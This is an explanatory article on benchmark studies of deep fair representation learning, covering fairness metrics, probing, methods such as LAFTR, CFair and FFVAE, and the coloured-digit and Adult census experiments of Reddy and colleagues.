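# Benchmark studies of deep fair representation learning on tabular and image data: what they found about removing spurious correlations

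## What a fair representation is and how fairness is measured

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making predictions about people without relying on a sensitive attribute such as sex, age or skin type. A neural network that classifies scans or loan applications has an encoder, which turns each input into a vector of numbers called the representation, and a classifier, which turns the representation into a prediction. Plain training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the whole network to minimise the average error on the training data, so the representation can include any information that reduces that error. Fair representation learning also requires that nobody can work out the sensitive attribute from the representation.

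Researchers have compared fair representation learning methods on census tables, synthetic images, photographs and medical scans, and they disagree about whether the methods work. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) attribute part of this disagreement to evaluation. Researchers in different branches of the field test for different things, and often don't say which they are testing for.

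X is the input, Y is the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), A is the sensitive attribute (0 or 1), Z is the representation, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of people in group 0 who get a positive prediction.

### Spurious correlations, and why deleting a column is not enough

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but probably will not hold where people use the model. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on detecting such links, uses photographs of waterbirds as its example. If most of the birds appear in front of ponds or rivers, a classifier can score well by checking for water, but it then does badly on waterbirds on land.

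Plain training does not discourage a network from relying on spurious features. A common explanation for why networks use them is that they are often simpler than the real features. For example, blue pixels are easier to pick up than the outline of a boat. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves a trade-off implying that using spurious features can even improve performance, as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data.

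Sensitive attributes can enter a model by the same route. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, treat dependence on sex and dependence on background texture as two cases of one problem. Both make a model generalise badly, but dependence on sex also makes it distribute loans or interviews unequally. Deciding whether a particular link is spurious requires a judgement about the world. Disease rates, for example, differ between some populations, and Jones and colleagues leave it to domain experts to decide which differences are legitimate.

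Deleting the sensitive column before training does not remove the sensitive information, because other columns predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such columns redundant encodings. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give the example of ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere. Images have no sensitive column to delete. A photograph of a skin lesion, for example, also shows the patient's skin tone.

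### Lose the group, keep the rest

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) set the aim that the field still works towards. A representation should remove any information that would identify a person as a member of the protected group, and keep as much other information as possible. They envisioned an impartial party with access to the sensitive attribute building the encoder, and a vendor receiving only the representations, on which it may train any classifier.

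Their own encoder assigned each person, with certain probabilities, to a fixed set of prototypes, and they required both groups to land on each prototype k equally often:

P(Z = k | A = 1) = P(Z = k | A = 0) for every k

Cerrato and colleagues state the general version in terms of mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. The encoder should make I(Z; A) as small as possible while keeping I(Z; Y) above some minimum. If Z is independent of A, so is every prediction computed from Z alone, and a vendor with no other data on the same people could not favour a group even on purpose.

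Zemel and colleagues tested this reuse on Adult, a table of US census records usually used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. They trained a representation for the income task with gender as the sensitive attribute, then fitted a linear model to predict age from it. Compared with predicting age from the raw columns, accuracy fell by less than 7 per cent, and the difference between men and women in positive predictions fell by more than 97 per cent.

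That result is encouraging, but removing information about the group can conflict with keeping information about the task, because the same feature may carry both. At the end of their paper, Zemel and colleagues raised the harder case in which the outcome itself correlates with group membership. Their framework could handle quotas, and they left anything more general as an open problem.

### Measures of equality between groups

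Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The usual measure is the gap:

Demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |

This formula does not use the true label, which is the source of most complaints about parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives examples in which parity holds but the outcome is blatantly unfair to individuals. Zemel and colleagues describe an employer who interviews equal shares of both groups but deliberately picks unqualified members of one, expecting them to fail. Hardt and colleagues point out that a similar disparity can happen without malice when there is little training data for one group. Parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other repay their loans, a predictor that is right about everybody approves those same shares and has a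 parity gap of 0.2.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead. It requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same true label, so both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

True positive rate gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) |

False positive rate gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) |

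Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the true positive rate to be equal across groups. In the loan case, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions.

When the groups have different base rates (different shares of positive labels), no useful predictor can satisfy parity and equalised odds together. The algebra is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, and suppose equalised odds holds, so that one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR) apply to everybody. Group 0 then receives positive predictions at the rate p₀ × TPR + (1 − p₀) × FPR, and group 1 at the same expression with p₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

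Demographic parity gap = | p₀ − p₁ | × | TPR − FPR |

When base rates differ, the gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the predictions carry no information about the label. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the corresponding result for scores and, more generally, that if the two groups' data differ at all, satisfying a finite checklist of fairness criteria leaves some other criterion violated. Good results on two or three measures are therefore rather weak evidence of fairness in any wider sense.

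Other measures look at how well the model performs for each group:

Accuracy gap = | P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1) |

Worst-group accuracy = the smaller of P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) and P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1)

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) define the second idea using risk, or average loss. They look for the model with the lowest risk for its worst-off group. Some studies replace accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

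Papers differ in what they mean by a group. Tan and colleagues define a group as everyone who shares a value of the sensitive attribute. Work on spurious correlations often divides people or images further. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier framework by Sagawa and colleagues in which each combination of label and attribute is its own group, so waterbirds on land count separately from waterbirds on water. The two definitions can give very different worst-group figures for the same model, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

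Papers also differ in whether higher scores are better. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports one minus the gap, so 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible score. Its equalised odds score averages one minus the true positive rate gap and one minus the false positive rate gap. A model with gaps of 0.4 and 0 scores 0.8 on that scale, but would score 0.4 in a paper that reports the larger of the two gaps.

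### A worked example with coloured digits

Reddy and colleagues also provide a test case that uses handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The task is to classify each digit as even or odd, and background colour stands in for the sensitive attribute. In the training set, half the digits are even, and 10 per cent of the even digits and 90 per cent of the odd digits have a blue background. The rest have a red one. In the test set, half the even digits and half the odd digits have a blue background, and the rest have a red one.

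A set of 1,000 training images then contains 450 red even digits, 50 blue even digits, 50 red odd digits and 450 blue odd digits. Classifying every red digit as even and every blue digit as odd is correct for 900 of them, or 90 per cent. On the balanced test, the same rule is correct 50 per cent of the time, the same as random guessing.

A second rule looks only at the digit's shape and is right 85 per cent of the time (an invented figure) for every combination of colour and digit type. The table shows how both rules score on a same-distribution test, which repeats the training colours, and on the balanced test. The balanced test is a shifted test because it lacks the correlation.

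| Measure | Colour rule, same-distribution | Colour rule, balanced | Shape rule, same-distribution | Shape rule, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Demographic parity gap | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| True positive rate gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gap between colours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy, groups by colour | 90% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
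| Worst-group accuracy, groups by colour and digit type | 0% | 0% | 85% | 85% |

On the balanced test, the colour rule classifies every red digit as even and every blue digit as odd, so its parity gap and both of its odds gaps are 1. The shape rule has none of these gaps. On Reddy and colleagues' scale, the colour rule's three gaps would each score 0.

In the same-distribution columns, the colour rule is 90 per cent accurate and the shape rule 85, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the colour rule. Worst-group accuracy by colour would not reveal the rule's reliance on colour, since it is right about 90 per cent of both red and blue digits. Only grouping by both colour and whether the digit is even reveals it, because the colour rule is wrong about every red odd digit and every blue even digit. The shape rule has a parity gap of 0.56 even though it ignores colour, because most red digits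 in that test are even and most blue digits are odd. The formula above gives this gap as the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, or (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.56.

### Checking the representation with a probe

None of these measures looks at the representation itself. For that, researchers freeze the encoder and train a separate classifier, a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from its output. With g as the probe,

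Probe accuracy = P(g(Z) = A)

and low is good. If the groups are equally large, guessing scores 50 per cent. If one group makes up 70 per cent of the data, naming that group every time scores 70, so many papers report balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each group) or AUC, where uninformed guessing scores 0.5 whatever the group sizes.

Zemel and colleagues ran an early version of this test with a linear probe. On all three of their datasets, the probe's accuracy fell far below its level on the raw data, towards 50 per cent. They noted that the result was specific to their way of predicting the attribute, a caveat that has proved important. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is always 0.5 for blue digits and is 0 or 1, equally often, for red ones. Both colours average 0.5. With equal numbers of each colour, a logistic regression fits a slope of zero and does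 no better than chance, while a probe that can test whether the number is 0.5 is right every time.

This also happens with real representations. In *FairSplit* (2026), the method ran on frozen features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, and linear probes recovered the attribute from the supposedly fair part of the representation with a balanced accuracy of only 50 to 64 per cent. A small neural network still recovered it in every setting. When a probe performs at chance, that is evidence only that it and weaker probes cannot recover the attribute. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, had warned that downstream users might recover the attribute with stronger models than the ones used to hide it.

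A probe can also miss information that shows up only among people with the same label. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives an example on Adult. After plain training, probes predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.93. Training for independence between Z and A lowered this to 0.56 to 0.58 across several kinds of probe, which looks like near-complete removal. Yet within a single label class, the best probe still reached 0.85. Training for independence within each class gave a slightly higher overall AUC, 0.61 to 0.62, but only 0.56 within a class. The overall AUC is relevant to demographic parity, and the within-class AUC to equalised odds.

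A probe can also score low because the encoder has discarded all information, so it is sensible to probe for the label as well. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did both. A linear probe for the sensitive attribute had an AUC of 0.746 on the embeddings of an ordinary tabular model and 0.542 after training to remove the attribute. The results of the label probes suggested that the removal was selective.

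### Three questions for a benchmark

A benchmark can test whether predictions are equal across groups, using the gaps; whether the attribute is gone from the representation, using probes; and whether the model still performs well when the correlation disappears, using shifted test data. Cerrato and colleagues call the first "fair allocation" and the second "invariant representations", and regard the second as the main selling point of fair representation learning. Jones and colleagues separate the first from the third. They also distinguish a line of work that tries to raise every group's performance on data from the training distribution, where the correlation is still present and useful.

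Li and colleagues read 415 papers and found persistent confusion between two problems, uneven performance across groups and predictions that depend on an attribute. Several papers cited one problem as their motivation but addressed the other.

A representation can easily pass on some of these questions and fail on others. An encoder that outputs the same number for every digit passes on the first two, because every gap is zero and no probe can beat chance, but its classifier is right only half the time. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about a model that gives everyone a positive prediction, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless.

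A more realistic example shows the difference between the first question and the second. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers for each digit: the shape rule's prediction, which is right 85 per cent of the time, and the background colour. The classifier uses only the first number. On the balanced test, its accuracy is still 85 per cent and its predictions are equal across colours by every measure in the table, but a probe can recover the colour from the encoder's output every time.

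This matters when someone else uses the representation. If a vendor trains a new classifier on these two numbers, with the original colours and no fairness constraint, colour will predict the label correctly more often than shape. If the two make their errors independently, the classifier does best on the training data by following colour whenever they disagree. This reproduces the rule "red means even", which is 50 per cent accurate on the balanced test. Reddy and colleagues found a comparable problem in trained networks. In many cases the fairness methods gave more equal predictions than plain training, but the probe recovered more of the sensitive attribute from their representations than from those of plain training.

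## How the methods under test try to remove a sensitive attribute

Nothing in plain training counts against the colour rule for the coloured digits, which is right about 90 per cent of the training images. Fair representation learning adds a second term to the loss, so that relying on colour has a cost. In their ten-year review of the field, Cerrato and colleagues give the form that most methods share:

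Loss = (1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss

The task loss measures how badly the classifier predicts Y, and the fairness loss measures how strongly the representation or the predictions depend on A. The weight γ ranges from 0, which is plain training, to 1, where only the fairness loss counts and an encoder can minimize it by giving every input the same output.

In the digits example, if the task loss is the error rate and the fairness loss is the demographic parity gap, both measured on the training set, the total loss is (1 − γ) × 0.10 + γ × 1 for the colour rule, (1 − γ) × 0.15 + γ × 0.56 for the shape rule, and (1 − γ) × 0.50 for calling every digit even. The colour rule has the lowest loss while γ is below about 0.10, the shape rule from there to about 0.38, and calling every digit even beyond that. A large weight on parity therefore gives a useless model a lower loss than the shape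 rule, which ignores colour. If the fairness loss is instead the average of the two equalised odds gaps, the shape rule has a fairness loss of zero and the lowest total loss at every weight between about 0.05 and 1.

With real networks nobody knows these thresholds in advance, so researchers train at many weights and plot accuracy against fairness.

Every fairness loss described here takes A as an input, so someone has to identify the attribute and label it in the training data. Reddy and colleagues warn that an annotator can easily miss a small feature. For example, wearing glasses can correlate with age, and a method without labels for glasses will most likely not remove that correlation.

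Benchmarks still test these methods, which date from 2013 to 2022. Newer work, such as *FairSplit* and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, applies the idea of removing a sensitive attribute to general-purpose models.

### Prototypes

The oldest of the methods is LFR (Learned Fair Representations), the prototype encoder of Zemel and colleagues. Each prototype k has a location v_k among the input data, and a person is more likely to land on a nearby prototype than on a distant one:

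P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Here d is a weighted squared distance. Training adjusts the prototypes' locations, the distance weights and a score between 0 and 1 for each prototype, so as to minimise

Loss = w_z × Σ_k | M_k(1) − M_k(0) | + w_x × reconstruction error + w_y × prediction error

M_k(a) is the average probability that a member of group a is assigned to prototype k. The prediction for each person is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by that person's assignment probabilities. If both groups have the same M_k for every prototype, their average predictions are equal. The reconstruction error measures the difference between each person's original data and the model's reconstruction of it, which is a weighted average of the prototypes.

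The trained model can assign new people to prototypes, but it uses separate distance weights for each group, so it needs each person's sensitive attribute A at test time.

The fairness term compares only each group's average prototype probabilities. Suppose there are two prototypes, and everyone in group 0 has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half has 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5 for each prototype, so the fairness term is zero, yet a vendor who receives the probabilities can identify every person's group. The vendor would learn nothing about the group if it received only one prototype per person, drawn at random using those probabilities.

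### Adversarial training

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed penalty with a second neural network, the adversary, which tries to predict A from Z. The better it does, the higher the fairness loss. Their full model also has an encoder, a classifier and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the representation:

Loss = α × prediction error + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

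Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The encoder turns a small batch of examples into representations, and the other networks make their predictions from these.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the adversary to raise its score, leaving the other networks fixed.
3. On the next batch it holds the adversary fixed and adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower the whole loss, including the adversary's score.

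These steps repeat until training stops. Setting β to 0 leaves out the decoder, which makes sense if the representation will serve only one task.

Edwards and Storkey had no proof that this process converges, and they noted that it can stall because the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good and unhelpful ones if it is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90 per cent and pausing the other networks when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60 per cent.

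Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept this structure but matched the adversary's score to the fairness criterion. Their method, LAFTR, uses the following score for demographic parity:

Adversary's score = 1 − (average error on group 0 + average error on group 1)

Averaging the adversary's score within each group keeps the larger group from dominating it. A perfect adversary scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Edwards and Storkey had used the ordinary log-loss, which can misdirect the adversary when the groups differ in size.

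Madras and colleagues proved that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. If a classifier gives positive predictions to 70 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, for example, an adversary could copy it and guess "group 0" for every positive prediction and "group 1" for every negative one. This adversary would misclassify 30 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, so its score would be 1 − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3, which equals the parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high as this copy, so if the best adversary scores zero, every classifier's gap must be zero.

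For equalised odds, the adversary receives the true label along with Z. Its score is 2 minus the sum of four average errors, one for each combination of group and label. This score bounds the sum of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. For equal opportunity, only people with one of the two labels count. Hardt and colleagues used Y = 1, Madras and colleagues used Y = 0, and Reddy and colleagues test both, so their benchmark has four versions of LAFTR.

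After training, LAFTR keeps only the encoder, and anyone can then fit a new classifier to the frozen representations without a fairness term. In the original experiments, the encoder took the sensitive attribute A as an input along with the features X, so it also needed the attribute for new people. Madras and colleagues gave the decoder full weight when the representation had to serve tasks not specified in advance, because the encoder would otherwise have lost information that the original label did not require.

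The guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, which training only approximates. Edwards and Storkey state explicitly that their version of the bound requires the downstream classifier to belong to the same family of models as the adversary. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a vendor with a more powerful network. There is a hint of this problem in Madras and colleagues' own check, where a separately trained network predicted patients' age group from LAFTR's representations with 76.1 per cent accuracy, compared with about 74 per cent for always guessing the larger group.

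A related design gives the adversary only the final prediction and, for some criteria, the label. With an ideal adversary, this is equivalent to adding the fairness gap to the loss. This design can make predictions equal across groups, but the representation can still contain the attribute. Reddy and colleagues tried one such method and dropped it because its training was very unstable.

### Alignment within each label class

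Matching the overall distribution of representations across the two groups makes the label harder to predict when base rates differ. In the training data, 90% of red digits are even, compared with 10% of blue digits, so any representation that clearly separates even digits from odd ones must be distributed differently for the two colours.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, match the groups separately within each label class. Red even digits should have the same distribution of representations as blue even digits, and red odd digits the same as blue odd digits, but even and odd digits can differ as much as the task requires. Their method, CFair, has two adversaries, one for examples with Y = 0 and one for examples with Y = 1. It uses the balanced error, which for the classifier is

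Balanced error = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

For an adversary, it is the sum of the error rates on the two groups. Each adversary minimises its own balanced error, while the encoder and classifier minimise

Loss = classifier's balanced error − λ × (sum of the two adversaries' balanced errors)

If the representations match perfectly within each class, every classifier that uses them satisfies equalised odds. The balanced error in the task term serves another purpose, which is to keep accuracy similar across groups. Zhao and colleagues show that, under equalised odds,

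Accuracy gap = | p₀ − p₁ | × | false positive rate − false negative rate |

so keeping both error rates low also keeps the accuracy gap small.

Gradient descent cannot minimise error counts directly, so CFair uses cross-entropy, a smooth substitute, and weights each example by the inverse of its class's frequency. In the Adult census data, 24.6 per cent of people earn more than $50,000, so a mistake about a high earner counts about three times as much as a mistake about anyone else. This weighting lowered CFair's overall accuracy on Adult, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A variant, CFair-EO, uses unweighted cross-entropy for the task and applies the balanced error only to the adversaries. Neither version needs A at test time.

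Like LAFTR, CFair has a problem with weak adversaries, and dividing the data by label can make it worse. Of the 30,162 training records in Adult, only about 1,100 are of women who earn more than 50,000 dollars. The adversary for high earners has to learn to distinguish women from men using only those examples of women.

Alignment within classes also leaves some information about A by design. If the representation reveals whether a training digit is even, guessing "red" for even digits and "blue" for odd ones is right 90 per cent of the time. A probe that beats chance on such data shows that some information about the attribute remains, but it isn't evidence that CFair failed to align the groups within each class.

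### Splitting the representation

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, try to collect the sensitive information in one place and then delete it. Their method, FFVAE, is a kind of variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE the encoder maps each input to a distribution over representations, called codes, the decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. FFVAE divides the code into b, which has one number for each sensitive attribute, and z, which holds everything else. Training maximises the average of

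log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) − γ KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) Π_j q(b_j) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards each number in b for predicting its own attribute. The third is a total-correlation penalty, which is zero only when z and the numbers in b are all independent. The last term is the usual VAE penalty.

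The total correlation is hard to calculate, so Creager and colleagues estimate it with another adversary. They shuffle the parts of the codes between examples in a batch, so that one image's z is paired with another image's b. Shuffling removes any dependence between the parts. The adversary learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and the penalty grows as the two become easier to tell apart. This method did not scale to CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, so they used a different estimator with a known bias for that dataset.

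The encoder doesn't need the attributes at test time. A user removes an attribute by deleting its number from b or replacing that number with random noise. Deleting two numbers removes a combination, such as sex and age. So one trained encoder can serve users with different requirements, provided each attribute had labels during training. Disentanglement can also work without attribute labels. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that more disentangled representations consistently went with fairer predictions.

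Removing the attribute is harder when it is correlated with a feature that the task needs. Creager and colleagues note that research on disentanglement offers little guidance about correlated attributes. For the coloured digits, the ideal code would put colour in b and shape in z. But colour and evenness are strongly correlated in the training set, so b and z would not be independent, and the third term penalises that code. The encoder can reduce the penalty by dropping information about shape, or by moving some of it from z into b, where the user will delete it. If the penalty is too small, colour can remain in z even after the user deletes b, because the second term puts colour into b without removing it from z.

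### Matching distributions directly

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) also starts from a VAE, but it gives the sensitive attribute A to both the encoder and the decoder. Since the decoder already has A, z doesn't need to carry it for reconstruction. The model's prior also treats A and z as independent sources of the data.

When the label and the attribute correlate, this setup can produce a z that is useless for predicting the label. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a second layer of hidden variables, which ties z to the label, and train a classifier on z at the same time. Information about the label can bring information about A with it. To remove what leaks in, they subtract a multiple of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the training objective:

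MMD = ‖ average of ψ(z) over group 0 − average of ψ(z) over group 1 ‖²

The function ψ turns each z into a list of features, and the choice of features determines which differences the penalty measures. The representation described earlier is always 0.5 for blue digits and is 0 or 1, equally often, for red ones. If ψ(z) is just z, both averages are 0.5 and the penalty is zero. If ψ also includes z², the averages of z² are 0.25 for blue and 0.5 for red, so the penalty is above zero. Louizos and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which in effect compares all moments of z, so with unlimited data the penalty is zero only when the distributions match. They approximate the kernel with 500 random features to save computing time.

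The MMD penalty has the advantage of needing no adversary to balance, but a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the MMD. The penalty also compares whole groups, regardless of label, so it conflicts with the task when base rates differ. The encoder needs the sensitive attribute A for every new person. At about the same time, Edwards and Storkey left open when an MMD penalty would be better than an adversary.

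### Layers of random bits

A more basic obstacle may keep all of these penalties from fully removing A. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the representation still contains all the information about A that was in the input, however scrambled. In their review, Cerrato and colleagues prove this for deterministic networks with unlimited numerical precision. Their theorem doesn't cover layers that add randomness or store only a few bits.

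Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, use a layer that does both. Each unit computes a probability and then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. With outputs this simple, the information that a unit T_i carries about A has an exact formula:

I(T_i; A) = H(T_i) − H(T_i | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If red and blue digits are equally common and a unit outputs 1 for 80 per cent of red digits and 20 per cent of blue ones, its output carries about 0.28 bits of information about colour. If it outputs 1 equally often for both, it carries none.

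The paper has two versions of the fairness loss. BinaryBernoulli adds up the information in the individual units, and BinaryMI estimates the information in the whole layer by counting how often each pattern of bits occurs. Only one layer has to be binary, and at test time the classifier uses the bits from that layer.

The paper presents the BinaryBernoulli sum as an upper bound on the information in the whole layer, but it is not always one. For example, two units could each output 1 half the time for both colours, but always agree for red digits and always disagree for blue ones. Each unit alone carries no information about colour, so the sum is zero, yet the pair always identifies the colour. BinaryMI would detect this, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit, so twenty units have more than a million, far more than most datasets can cover.

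### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing examples. The supervised version pulls together the representations of images that share a label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. On the coloured digits, the encoder can easily do both by separating the images by colour.

FSCL, the loss from *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022), still pulls a red even digit towards even digits of both colours, but pushes it away only from red odd digits. Because both are red, the encoder can't use colour to separate them. FSCL+, a variant, adds a normalisation step meant to make representations equally compact, and classes equally well separated, in every group. This step improved equalised odds on CelebA with little or no loss of accuracy. After training, the user keeps the encoder and fits a classifier to its output.

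FSCL depends on rare combinations. Red odd digits make up 5 per cent of the training set, so a batch of 128 images contains about six of them. FSCL also has no term that measures how much information about A remains, so only a probe can check that.

### Rivals that leave the attribute in place

Benchmarks often include methods that change how the model uses the attribute without trying to erase it. Resampling is the simplest. If training draws each blue even digit and each red odd digit nine times as often as each of the others, all four combinations appear equally often and the colour rule is right only half the time. Training then repeats the same 100 images many times, and the network may memorise them.

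Another option is to train a separate classifier for each group and use A at test time to choose between them. Colour is constant within each group, so neither classifier can use it as a feature. But 90 per cent of the red training digits are even, so a classifier for red digits can do well by calling nearly everything even. Together, the two classifiers may still predict from colour whether a digit is even or odd.

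GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

Loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

The groups are usually combinations of label and attribute. With these groups, GroupDRO favours the shape rule over the colour rule, even though the colour rule is better on average. It needs attribute labels only during training. As with resampling, a large network can memorise the small groups, which lowers their training loss without improving performance on new data.

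Last-layer retraining, known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with a model trained in the ordinary way. It then freezes the encoder and refits only the final linear layer on a small dataset in which all combinations of class and sensitive attribute are equally common. This assumes that ordinary training has already learned both the spurious feature and the real one, and has only weighted them wrongly. With coloured digits, for example, a new final layer cannot recover shape if the encoder never learned it. If the encoder did learn shape, the retrained model can do well on balanced data while its representation still reveals each digit's colour.

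## A controlled study on coloured digits and census records

The coloured digits come from a benchmark that Reddy and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2021. They wanted to find the conditions under which fairness methods fail. Researchers cannot strengthen the link between a sensitive attribute and the label in real records without changing anything else, so the team built an image dataset in which they could. They then looked for similar conditions in the Adult census data.

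The study covered about 3,000 models, which took 14 days to train on two graphics processors. It tested LAFTR with each of its four fairness criteria, both versions of CFair, and FFVAE. The baselines were two kinds of network with plain training. In the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The convolutional network (CNN), which was run only on the digits, detects small local patterns across an image.

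### Building the two datasets

The image dataset, CI-MNIST (Correlated and Imbalanced MNIST), is based on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Reddy and colleagues padded each picture from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32, coloured the background blue or red with random noise, and drew a grey box, four pixels by four, at the top left or top right. The label is whether the digit is even, so the background and the box are both irrelevant to the task. The background fills most of the frame, and the box covers 16 of its 1,024 pixels. Reddy and colleagues chose features that a network would detect easily but have trouble discarding.

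One pair of numbers sets the shares of even and odd digits that have a blue background, and a second pair sets the shares that have a box on the left. At (0.1, 0.1), blue is rare but carries no information about the label, while at (0.1, 0.9), the split in the worked example, colour predicts the label 90 per cent of the time. Box position and colour are never correlated. The training set has 50,000 images, half of them even digits, and the validation and test sets have 10,000 each.

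Adult has no such controls, so Reddy and colleagues varied the definition of the disadvantaged group. The label is still high income, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person's age falls in a chosen range. Different ranges give different relationships with income:

| Ages in the disadvantaged group | Share of high earners | Share of low earners | People in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
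| 25 to 43 | 50% | 50% | 7,336 |
| 32 to 35 | 10% | 10% | 1,708 |
| 71 to 74 | 1% | 1% | 208 |
| 38 to 59 | 66% | 33% | 5,480 |
| Under 30 | 6% | 36% | 908 |

This is a clever way to get several datasets out of one, but it changes the group's age as well as the ratios. Moving from the first row to the third makes the group rare and replaces people in their twenties to early forties with people in their seventies, whose incomes may be harder to predict for reasons other than rarity.

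The test set is always balanced for both colour and the position of the box. For Adult, Reddy and colleagues discarded test records until all four combinations of age group and income were equally common, so the test set shrinks to 208 people, or 52 per combination, when the group is rare. With so few people, sampling error alone can easily move the difference between two groups' true positive rates by nine points. Averaging over several training runs does not reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same 208 people.

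Balance also disposes of the usual complaint about demographic parity, because a perfect model has no parity gap on such a test.

### A rare group and a correlated group

The table shows results for four versions of the coloured digits. The two percentages in each heading are the shares of even and odd training digits with a blue background. Each cell gives accuracy on the balanced test, then the parity score, which is one minus the gap. The LAFTR ranges cover its four variants. CFair and CFair-EO are the same method here because half the digits are even.

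| Method | Balanced (50%, 50%) | Blue rare (1%, 1%) | Correlated (10%, 90%) | Correlated (1%, 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 95%, 0.98 | 84%, 0.76 | 81%, 0.65 | 56%, 0.14 |
| CNN | 96%, 0.99 | 96%, 0.99 | 88%, 0.79 | 56%, 0.12 |
| CFair | 94%, 0.98 | 85%, 0.78 | 82%, 0.65 | 55%, 0.09 |
| FFVAE | 91%, 0.98 | 85%, 0.97 | 71%, 0.45 | 51%, 0.03 |
| LAFTR | 96–97%, 0.99 | 95–96%, 0.97–0.99 | 91–92%, 0.85–0.86 | 64–67%, 0.28–0.34 |

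When 10 per cent of the digits were blue, every method stayed within about two percentage points of its accuracy on balanced colours. At 0.1 per cent, where the training set contains only 25 blue digits of each type, accuracy on blue digits fell sharply for some methods, to 58 per cent for the MLP, 60 per cent for CFair and 51 per cent for FFVAE. All three still classified more than 90 per cent of red digits correctly. The CNN, which used no fairness method, reached 88 per cent on blue digits, and LAFTR reached 84 to 89 per cent.

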